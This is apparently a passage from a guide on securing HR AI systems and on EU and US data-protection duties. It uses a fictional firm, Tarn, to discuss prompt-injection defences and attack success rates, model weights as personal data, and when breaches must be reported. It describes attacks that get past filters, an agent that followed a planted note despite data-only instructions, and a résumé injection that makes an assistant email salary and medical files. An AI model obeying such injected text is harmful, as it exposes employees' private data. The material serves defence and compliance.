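A filter, often using a second model, checks text for injected instructions before the main model reads it. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's tools, one of which audits the agent's behaviour, cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks.

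A real attacker can change the wording until something gets through, as the EchoLeak researchers did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection failed to stop stronger attacks adapted to them. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword them. A vendor's patch may have the same weakness. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) judged that Microsoft's fix for an attack on a customer-service agent was mainly a classifier that blocked the reported text.

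False alarms are another problem. Suppose Tarn receives 10,000 résumés a year and ten contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the other résumés will flag nine correctly and about 100 by mistake, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. If Tarn rejected every flagged applicant, most of the people it rejected would have done nothing wrong.

Using filters, marking which text is data, and training models to prioritize their operators' instructions all still make attacks harder. Tarn can use all three, as long as it doesn't rely on them to protect the personnel files.

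### Success rates in 2026

Newer models follow injected instructions much less often, but the measured success rate of attacks depends on the test and the number of attempts. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Anthropic models. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the others from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed.

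| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Older test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Fable 5 | Newer Gray Swan test | – | 2.8% after 15 |
| Mythos 5 | Newer Gray Swan test | – | 2.6% after 15 |
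| Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953^10 = 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them. But the rate for one attempt is still a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who at Tarn could submit applications under many names.

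The setting matters at least as much. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

The newer Gray Swan test covers coding, tool use and screen control with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic helped develop it with Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and US, and published the results for its own models. At a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, about four in 200 attackers who tried that many times would succeed.

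In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and equally difficult, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the newer test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

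Other tests give higher rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a table of results from May, shows 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reco, a security vendor, planted a false internal note in a customer record and gave the record to an agent running on Fable 5. The agent had been told to treat such records only as data, but it followed the note and searched for an unrelated company's deals. One successful attack doesn't give a rate, but it shows that a low benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent connected to real records will resist injection.

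### Limiting what the system can do

Since the model may follow an injected instruction, it is safer to restrict what can happen when it does. David C recommends doing this with rules in ordinary software, which give the same result however persuasive the text is. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on this approach in 2025, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues with setting out designs for different situations the same year.

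One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An applicant can't open Pereira's file, so the assistant can't either while the applicant's résumé is in its prompt. The table applies this rule and three other restrictions to Tarn.

| Restriction | How it works at Tarn | What Tarn loses |
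|---|---|---|
| Reduced privileges | The assistant can't open personnel files or send email while it reads a résumé | It can't compare applicants with the current team |
| A fixed plan | Software sets the steps from the recruiter's question, before the model reads any résumé | The assistant can't follow up on something unexpected |
| Fixed fields | A model without tools reads the résumé and returns only years of experience, languages and licences | Anything that doesn't fit a field, such as the reason for a career break |
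| Human approval | A recruiter checks each email before it goes out | Time, and some of the point of having an agent |

Each restriction leaves some risk. If a fixed plan includes sending an email, injected text could still change the email's contents. Fixed fields keep instructions out of the main model only if the software accepts only numbers and items from a list, because a free-text field could contain the injected text.

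Salesforce recommended human approval after the attack on Agentforce. Naor Paz, the head of Capsule, objected that an agent that needs approval for every step is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". Capsule sells an alternative that uses small language models to check each action, but these can make mistakes like any other filter.

Tarn could ask for approval only when the assistant sends email outside the company. If the assistant sends 400 emails a day, 20 of them external, and each check takes 30 seconds, checking only the external ones would take ten minutes a day instead of more than three hours.

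Emails to applicants need particular care, because the address on file may belong to the attacker. Tarn could send them from fixed templates that contain the interview date and nothing written by the model. Replies would be less personal, but they could not include Pereira's salary.

These designs protect the personnel files much better than they protect the ranking. A résumé is supposed to influence its own score, so Tarn can't cut the connection between the text and the result. Fixed fields would block an instruction to approve the applicant, but the applicant could still claim 15 years of experience instead of five. A recruiter has to check the facts that decide who gets an interview.

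David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high. Tarn might accept that risk for an assistant that summarises résumés, but still keep grievance files away from any agent that reads text from outside the company.

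## When a model or its by-products are personal data

If an intruder copies the weights of one of Tarn's models, EU law on reporting breaches applies only if the intruder reached personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A payroll table fits this definition, but regulators have disagreed about whether weights do, since they are a list of numbers without names.

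The classification also matters when there has been no incident. If weights are personal data, Tarn needs a legal ground to keep or share them, must delete them when it no longer needs them, and may have to handle requests from employees to erase their data from the weights.

### The argument in three premises

The case for treating a model trained on staff records as personal data has three premises.

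1. Information about identifiable people remains in the model's parameters (its weights).
2. Someone can obtain that information by means reasonably likely to be used.
3. Turning information into numbers does not change whom it is about.

If all three are true, the file of weights is personal data, just as a personnel file is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts that they are true of some models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The best evidence for the first premise comes from language models that repeat phone numbers from their fine-tuning data. The premise is much less plausible for the simple version of Tarn's resignation-risk model, which condenses thousands of rows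 into four numbers.

The second premise comes from the GDPR's test of whether a person is identifiable. The test takes account of cost, time and available technology, and what other people could do as well as the organisation. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means of identification doesn't count if it is impossible, illegal or disproportionately laborious, so that the risk of identification appears insignificant in practice.

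The third premise is a reply to the objection that the file contains no names. A salary list that only payroll software can open is still a salary list, and the EDPB applies the same reasoning to a model's parameters.

*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) had already supported the conclusion by comparing a model that is open to inversion to pseudonymised data. Pseudonymised data replaces names with codes, and it remains personal data for anyone who can use the key that links the codes to people. In the comparison, the model corresponds to the coded data, and the attacker's other information about the same people corresponds to the key. The paper also cites Breyer, a 2016 case in which the Court held that the data and the information needed to identify people can be held by different parties. On the paper's reading, a person's membership of a training set is personal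 data too, because the definition covers "any information", however trivial.

The analogy is imperfect because a key always returns the correct name, while inversion returns a guess that may reflect only a pattern in the population. Veale and colleagues themselves knew of no such attacks outside research at the time, and they found it arbitrary that people's rights over a model should depend on whether it has a security flaw.

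### The test in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data from its training set. The EDPB's examples include a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice. A model that Tarn fine-tuned on personnel files to answer questions about named employees would not be anonymous either.

For other models, regulators decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, the likelihood is insignificant both that somebody will extract that person's data directly from the model and that somebody will obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators assess both likelihoods by considering all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

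The words "any person" mean that the risk can't be averaged across employees. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of extracting the details of each of 4,999 employees and a 60% chance of extracting those of one more, Pereira. The average is 0.11%, but the model still fails the test because of the risk to Pereira.

The EDPB also lists evidence that regulators should consider. The examples for Tarn's résumé ranker in the last column are illustrative.

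| Area | What regulators examine | What Tarn could show |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Steps to avoid or limit personal data | Recruiters' private notes stayed out of the training set |
| Preparation | Filtering, data minimisation, and use of anonymous or pseudonymised data | A script removed names and phone numbers from the applications |
| Training | Methods that reduce overfitting, and differential privacy | Error rates on training and new records, and the value of ε |
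| Outputs | Measures that make queries less likely to reveal data | The software returns only "interview" or "reject" |
| Analysis | Audits and code reviews | A reviewer confirmed that the training run used the planned settings |
| Testing | How often and how well the organisation tested known attacks, including inversion, membership inference and repetition of training data | Results for the most exposed applicants, from both queries and weights |
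| Documents | Risk assessments, advice from the data protection officer, test reports, and the ratio of training data to parameters | A dated file for each quarterly version |

The presence or absence of any one of these items is not decisive, and a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the organisation has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Tarn therefore can't call a model anonymous just because nobody has attacked it yet.

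### Facts about a person and patterns in a workforce

As earlier sections noted, a model can help someone guess Pereira's sick leave from a pattern in the workforce without having retained any of her data. The 2024 test does not resolve this difficulty, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) address it. The guidelines are still provisional. The EDPB adopted them in July for public consultation, which ran until 30 October, according to Chatzitheodorou in *It's all 'relative'*.

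Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data under examination, and could not have come from general knowledge or the population at large. If nobody can tell how the inference was made, the organisation can compare two versions of the data, one produced with the person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well on both, it doesn't depend on those records.

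Membership inference uses shadow models to make a similar comparison. Jayaraman and Evans also made one when they retrained their hospital network without the exposed patients. Under the draft, only inferences that stopped working after the retraining might make the network personal data. But some of the change was probably chance, because retraining also exposed other people. Tarn would have to repeat the training several times with and without an employee's record before drawing a conclusion about that employee.

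An attacker must also know which guesses to trust. In one of the draft's examples, someone infers salaries across a large organisation but gets only one right with significant confidence, and can't tell whose. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful inference. By contrast, if a language model assigns higher probabilities to real phone numbers than to invented ones, the attacker can use those probabilities to tell them apart.

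An anonymous model can still harm people. If a manager uses a workforce pattern from the model to write "probably often ill" beside Pereira's name, that note is personal data.

### The Hamburg regulator's objection

In July 2024, five months before the Opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's regional regulators, reached the opposite conclusion about language models. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) states that these models do not store personal data.

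The Commissioner's argument starts from how a model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters record how fragments tend to follow one another across all the training text, and no fragment identifies anybody. An IP address or an exam answer, by contrast, has a specific link to one person. On this view, the parameters are not personal data, so there is no need to ask what an attacker could do.

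A model can contain personal data even if no single parameter identifies anyone, just as a printed personnel file identifies people through the arrangement of its letters. If a model completes "Employee: Joan Pereira. Reason for absence:" with her injury because it memorised her form, its parameters together contain that connection. One recovered sentence about one person is enough for the EDPB's test, even though, as the Commissioner points out, a model differs from an encrypted file because no key can restore the complete training data.

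The Commissioner's second argument is that extraction takes expertise and time, that checking the results requires the original training data, and that getting around a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. This argument is better than the first, but its strength depends on the attacker. Output that matches a real name can be a coincidence, as it often was in the experiments on discharge summaries. However, the EDPB considers most documented re-identification techniques increasingly accessible and expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. It generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A company whose model weights have just been stolen can hardly assume that the thief will obey it.

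The position paper *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the other side of the dispute. It bases its case on memorisation, which it says increases with a model's capacity. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*, arguing that the prompt is the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are likely in each application.

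The dispute has a limited effect on incident response. Even the Hamburg Commissioner applies the GDPR to training data, prompts, outputs and database queries, and tells companies to prevent extraction. Denmark's regulator also assumed in 2023 that a model is not personal data in itself. But according to Francis, Do and Gray's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, it would treat an attack that re-identifies people in the training data as a data breach. The EDPB speaks for the regulators jointly and its Opinion is later, so Tarn would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg paper alone.

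### Whose means of identification count

The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

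The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025) states that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. Codes can prevent a recipient from identifying people, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the recipient must not be able to reverse them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the Court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view when the SRB collected the comments. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, which uses the same concept of personal data as the GDPR.

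Under the ruling, Tarn has to ask who holds a file and what other information they have. Tarn is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and its HR database is about the best means anyone could have of linking that data to employees. If a vendor works on Tarn's instructions as a processor, the EDPB's draft assesses the data from Tarn's perspective for both of them. A search service that stores embeddings for Tarn therefore can't call them anonymous just because it never receives the names.

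If a university used the same embeddings for its own research, whether they were personal data for the university would depend on its own means of identifying employees. But if it were likely to pass them to someone who could identify employees, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for the university as well. The ruling did not concern breach notification, so it doesn't settle whose perspective counts after a theft.

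### Whether theft turns an anonymous model into personal data

Under paragraph 46 of the Opinion, regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. Suppose Tarn classed its résumé ranker as anonymous because only twelve recruiters can use it, the software returns one word, and no query has ever revealed an applicant's details. If an intruder then copies the weights, the limits on users and output no longer apply to that copy.

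The ranker may never have been anonymous. The EDPB requires organisations to consider unintended third parties, accidental disclosure and direct access to the model. If Tarn examined only what recruiters could learn from queries, it left out half the test. In that case, its mistake predates the theft, and it may have neglected other duties in the meantime.

Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, an incident can require a new assessment of whether data is anonymous, particularly if anonymity depended on keeping something confidential. The organisation then has to work out whether it must notify anyone. The draft also states that good security controls can mean that only authorised users have access by means reasonably likely to be used. A company with strong security could therefore have been right to treat a model or its by-products as anonymous before a theft, but have to treat them as personal data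 afterwards.

The theft does not change the weights, but it changes who holds them and the means available to them. If Tarn had attacked the weights directly and recovered nothing about individuals, the theft alone would not make the ranker personal data, though better attacks might later. If the ranker's anonymity depended on the software around it, the theft removes the basis for treating it as anonymous.

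Even before a theft, the risk may be too high to ignore. Suppose Tarn estimates a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a 50% chance that a thief could then recover a particular applicant's details. Over five years, the chance of a theft is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, and the chance that a thief could recover the applicant's details is 4.8%. Neither EDPB document sets a numerical threshold, but 4.8% is hard to call insignificant.

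Letting only employees use a model can also be a weaker safeguard in HR than elsewhere. In one of the draft's examples, a research institute concludes that a leaked medical table is very unlikely to reach people who know the patients. Tarn can't easily make that argument about a model trained on its own staff, because colleagues know roughly when Pereira was away and what job she does. The EDPB lists rogue employees and colleagues among the people an assessment may have to consider.

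### Tarn's artifacts one by one

The simple resignation-risk formula is probably anonymous. If Tarn trained it on 20,000 yearly rows, removing Pereira's six rows might change the weight for sick leave from 0.05 to 0.0499. Her score would still be 30%, and her manager could still work out that she took 19 sick days. The leak comes from the score, which Tarn calculated from her current record. That score is personal data, as are any explanation reports and saved results.

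A more complicated version could have a different status. A decision tree may have endpoints that contain only one employee. Veale and colleagues point out that a support vector machine, another common type of model, keeps some of its training records, so anyone who steals the file has copied employee data without an inversion attack. The inventory should therefore record each model's type as well as its purpose.

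Tarn should treat the ranker's fine-tuning adapter as personal data unless strong tests show otherwise. An adapter with 20 million weights has 500 for each of the 40,000 applications, which leaves much more room for individual details than the resignation formula has. The ranker learned to output decisions rather than résumés, which makes word-for-word leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out. Storing the adapter separately from the base model it needs to work gives no protection if anyone can download the base model.

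Tarn's embedding index is personal data because it includes the passages themselves. A copy that contains only embeddings is also personal data for Tarn, because Tarn can look up the matching passages, and outsiders may be able to recover the text by inversion. Tarn can't rely on the Hamburg paper to argue otherwise, because the paper uses "embeddings" for numbers inside a language model, not for a searchable index of company documents.

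Prompt logs are personal data under every view described here. They remain personal data when names are replaced with employee numbers, as long as Tarn can look up the numbers. The logs may also contain data about people who have never used the assistant, because a manager can ask about them.

Agent memory that contains notes about employees is personal data too, even if the notes are wrong. A planted note that puts Pereira's records under a colleague's number is still information about her. Some notes may concern only opening hours or software settings, but under the draft guidelines Tarn has to treat a mixed collection as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns its talks with global technology companies about agents, personalised tools and related model training.

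The case for treating a model as anonymous is strongest if it was trained with differential privacy and a small ε. The guarantee limits how much one record can change the result, which is close to what the draft's comparison measures. It applies to the weights themselves, so it still holds if they are stolen. For example, if an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Pereira's record was in the training data, access to the finished model could raise that estimate to at most 11% at ε = 0.1, ignoring δ.

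The EDPB mentions differential privacy as important evidence but does not say what value of ε would be acceptable. Tarn would have to show that the guarantee covers all of a person's rows together, and that the software implements it correctly. Veale and colleagues warn that protecting people with very unusual records can require so much noise that the results become useless. The training set and the logs remain personal data even if Tarn protects the weights well.

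### California's AB 1008

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents, including employees of the companies it covers, rights to see, correct and delete their personal information. Assembly Bill 1008 amended the act, effective 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The act now specifies that personal information can exist in physical, digital and "abstract digital" formats. Abstract digital formats include compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

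An earlier draft of the bill referred to the model weights of neural networks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records the dispute over those words. Industry groups objected that weights contain no personal data and that nobody could extract any in identifiable form. The bill's author compared language models to zip files and argued that a business could otherwise sell personal information by handing over a model instead of a spreadsheet. The author agreed to replace "model weights" with the present wording, which focuses on what a system can output rather than what the weights contain.

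Opinions differ on how much California's AB 1008 changed the law. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) told the board of the state's privacy agency that the bill restated existing law, which already gave people rights over personal information in AI systems. An industry coalition complained in CCIA's *CA AB 1008 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) that the bill never defined "AI systems" and would create confusion. Francis and colleagues add that a "system" could include the interface and other software around a model, so the law doesn't clearly make the weights personal information.

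Tarn's HR assistant is clearly capable of outputting personal information. The ranker would be too, if someone could make it repeat an applicant's phone number. Even the resignation formula might count, because it outputs a prediction about a named person, and the California act's definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile. The act could then cover a system whose weights are anonymous under EU law.

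The difference also affects deletion. Francis and colleagues cite a legislative analysis that suggests four ways to comply with a deletion request: filter the system's inputs and outputs, leave the person's data out of training, fine-tune the model, or edit its parameters. A filter might satisfy a former employee's request while leaving the information in the weights, where someone who stole the model could still extract it. AB 1008 also doesn't change California's breach-notification law, which defines personal information more narrowly.

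## When an attack must be reported

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data.

1. The measures that protect the data failed, or somebody got around them.
2. That failure led to a result. An attempt that achieves nothing is a security incident, but not a personal data breach.
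3. The result is on the list: destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure or access.
4. The data concerned is personal data.

The definition includes accidents, so a breach doesn't require an attacker. If Tarn fine-tuned a model on pay files and the model's output revealed a colleague's pay to a warehouse picker, that would also be a breach.

### Four events at Tarn

If an intruder copies the résumé ranker's fine-tuning adapter, the copying counts as access, so the breach is complete even if the intruder never extracts a name from the file. Only the fourth condition is open to argument, and Tarn treats the adapter as personal data for the reasons in the previous section. If the intruder copies only the four numbers in the simple resignation formula, Tarn has probably lost a trade secret but no personal data.

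The manager who entered forty versions of Joan Pereira's record had permission to use the dashboard, so it is less obvious that security failed. But Tarn gave him access so that he could manage staff, and he used it to work out her sick leave. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021*, a collection of example cases, treats a similar event as a breach, in which an employee copies customer data that he may use only for his job. Tarn can settle the other conditions by running the manager's queries again on the same version of the model. If 19 is the only number of sick days that fits the answers, he learned a fact about her health. If he saw only a flag, he could only guess at her sick leave, and it is doubtful that Tarn disclosed anything about it. If the queries came from a stolen account, showing the intruder her score was already a disclosure.

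In the poisoning example, an attacker changed 20 interview decisions to rejections in the recruitment database. This is a breach because the decisions are personal data about 20 past applicants and the attacker had no authority to alter them. Poisoning by other routes may not be a breach. For example, someone could submit invented applications through the public form without changing any real person's record or getting past a login.

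The injection is the clearest case. Hidden text in a résumé causes the HR assistant to email a salary file on 60 shift planners to an outside address. The file also lists the medical reasons why seven of them, including Pereira, can't work nights. The disclosure is unauthorised because Tarn never approved the recipient, even though the assistant uses a recruiter's valid permissions.

### Whether a wrong score is an alteration

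After the poisoning, a Velm College graduate who should have scored 55% scores 20% and gets no interview. The score is personal data, much like the examiner's comments on a candidate in Nowak, a 2017 Court of Justice case.

It is less clear that anybody altered the score. If Tarn scored an applicant at 55% in February and the poisoned ranker replaced that figure with 20% in April, stored data about the applicant changed because of a breach of security. But an applicant who first applied in May never had a correct score, so in ordinary language nothing was altered. The GDPR has a separate rule for data that is wrong from the start, the duty in Article 5 to keep personal data accurate.

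The narrower reading fits the text more closely, although a broader one is arguable. Both applicants lost an interview through the same attack, and the definition covers data "otherwise processed" as well as stored data, so an attacker who corrupts the calculation could be said to alter the data passing through it. The broader reading protects people better, but it stretches the word "alteration" and would count any wrong output that results from a security failure as a breach.

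Tarn does not usually need to settle this question. The 20 changed decisions are a breach on either reading, and the test for telling the regulator is the risk to "natural persons", who include people whose records the attacker did not change. Tarn must therefore consider the applicant from May when it assesses the risk. The duty to inform individuals is narrower because it covers only people whose data the breach affected. On the narrow reading, Tarn may not owe the May applicant a breach notice, but it still has to correct the score and should reconsider the application.

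### When the 72 hours start

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A notice sent after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay. Because the period starts when the controller becomes aware, a company that discovers in November that someone poisoned its data in January isn't automatically late, though it will have to explain why detection took ten months.

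Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022* on breach notification, a company is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. A company that receives a warning may first investigate for a short period. The 72-hour reporting period doesn't run during that time, but the company can't delay it by failing to investigate.

The standard of reasonable certainty is harder to apply to a model than to a stolen laptop. If an employee complains that the assistant revealed a colleague's salary, a saved copy of the original answer is enough, and Tarn shouldn't wait until it can reproduce the leak. A fall in the scores of Velm graduates only raises a suspicion, and Tarn reaches reasonable certainty when it finds that interview calendars contradict 20 entries in the database.

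A processor, such as the vendor that hosts the assistant's language model, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for this notice and makes no exception for low-risk breaches, because assessing the risk is the controller's job. According to the EDPB, the controller is in principle aware of the breach once the processor has told it.

A processor's delay doesn't always excuse the controller, though. In 2020 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 over a bug that had made some private tweets public. The American parent, acting as processor, had recognised by 3 January 2019 that the bug might be a reportable breach, but the Irish company's data protection officer heard of it only on 7 January. The Irish company notified the regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have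 known by 3 January, because its parent would have told it by then under an effective procedure.

### Three thresholds

The controller must keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including the facts, the effects and its response. It must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them.

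A company that can't decide whether there is a risk must notify the regulator, because it can't show that a risk is unlikely. That uncertainty alone doesn't require it to notify employees, although the regulator can order it to. Risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Harm includes discrimination, damaged reputation and lost confidentiality as well as fraud. The table gives a plausible assessment of each event.

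| Event | Personal data breach? | Notify the regulator? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the simple resignation formula | Probably not | No | No |
| Theft of the ranker's adapter | Yes | Yes, unless strong tests show that harm is unlikely | Depends on what a thief could extract |
| The manager's queries about Pereira | Yes, if the answers revealed her sick leave | Yes | Probably, since he could use it against her at work |
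| The poisoned ranker | Yes, because of the changed decisions | Yes, because applicants lost interviews | Yes for anyone whose stored score changed and who lost an interview, and probably not for the 20 past applicants |
| The emailed salary file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Article 34, the controller need not tell individuals if the data was unintelligible to the thief, for example because Tarn had encrypted the adapter and the key is safe, or if later action has removed the high risk. Asking the recipient of the salary file to delete it would not remove that risk, because the recipient is an attacker.

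### When nobody can list whose data leaked

A notice to the regulator must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and give a contact. "Where possible", it must also give the approximate number of people and records affected. The company may supply information in phases, so it can report a stolen model before it knows what information can be extracted from it.

Tarn trained the ranker's adapter on 40,000 applications, so the first notice could say that the theft concerns up to 40,000 applicants and that tests are under way to find out how many are exposed. If Tarn kept fine-tuning the same adapter each quarter, this upper limit must include people from earlier rounds, because an attacker may be able to recover text that the model has stopped repeating.

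Tarn can then attack its own copy of the adapter. If it tests 400 applicants chosen at random and recovers nothing about any of them, others could still be exposed. If 300 of the 40,000 applicants were exposed, a random sample of 400 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Tarn could tell the regulator that, at 95% confidence, the attacks it tried would work on fewer than about 300 people, though a better attack might work on more. If the test instead recovered details of four people, Tarn would estimate that about 400 applicants were exposed, but would know the names of only four.

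If the risk is high, Tarn would then have to write to everybody in the training set, including thousands who are probably safe. Article 34 allows a public announcement instead when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. Tarn might need that option for past applicants. If it deleted their applications on schedule but kept the adapter, it no longer has a list of their names or addresses, although the adapter may still contain their details.

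### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would set a 96-hour deadline for reporting breaches, raise the risk threshold for reporting, and introduce a common form and a single entry point for reports under several laws. A company must currently notify the regulator unless a risk is unlikely, but under the proposal it would have to do so only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025).

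The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's present definition of personal data and prefers national reporting points to a single European one. The Council's compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had restored the 72-hour reporting deadline and kept the high-risk threshold. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the October mandate proposes 96 hours and also revises which breaches companies must report, so the high-risk threshold appears to have survived.

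None of this is law. Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations can start only after Parliament adopts its own position, and that the proposal has received more than 1,000 amendments there. Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February and reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Tarn's plan should keep the 72-hour deadline and the existing threshold until a final text applies.

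The longer deadline would matter less than the higher threshold. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the 96-hour deadline to make little difference because companies already send a brief first notice and add details later. The higher threshold could mean that some incidents are not reported to the regulator at all. If Tarn's tests suggested that the stolen adapter posed a moderate risk, Tarn would have to report the theft under current rules but only record it internally under the proposal. The EU's data protection authorities support both changes in a joint opinion, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

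The higher threshold is a particular problem for attacks on models because a company often can't tell how much a thief could extract, and under the new wording that uncertainty would count against reporting. The May text would have reduced the problem somewhat by having the EDPB publish lists of circumstances that do and don't create a high risk. It also kept the duty to record every breach, so a regulator could check the company's reasoning afterwards.

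### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, covers harm that a high-risk system causes, whether or not any data leaked. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
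- serious harm to property or the environment

In HR, the third kind matters most. Poisoning a ranking model so that it marks down applicants over 50 would probably qualify, because EU law forbids age discrimination in recruitment. But poisoning it to mark down applicants from Velm College might not, since no EU rule stops an employer from preferring other colleges.

The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. Tarn built its ranker for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). If Tarn had bought the ranker, the vendor would be the provider, and Tarn would have to inform the vendor immediately and then the authority.

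A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authority. Retraining a poisoned ranker before then could break this rule.

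Employment systems don't have to meet these duties yet. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering applications, evaluating candidates and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. But Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June to an amendment that postpones the high-risk obligations, until 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The postponed rules include those that class a system as high-risk, so Article 73 won't apply to any employment system until then.

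Even after that date, the high-risk duties apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining Tarn's ranker each quarter on new decisions would count as a significant change. The delay does not affect the GDPR, under which an attack that alters or reveals applicants' data is already reportable.

### US state laws

Each US state has its own breach law, and most apply to employees as well as customers. Unlike the GDPR, these laws list the types of data they cover. California's statute applies when someone acquires computerised data without authority and so compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. Personal information usually means a name together with an unencrypted item from a list that includes Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers, medical information and biometric data. A financial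 account number counts only together with any code needed to access the account. A login name with its password also counts.

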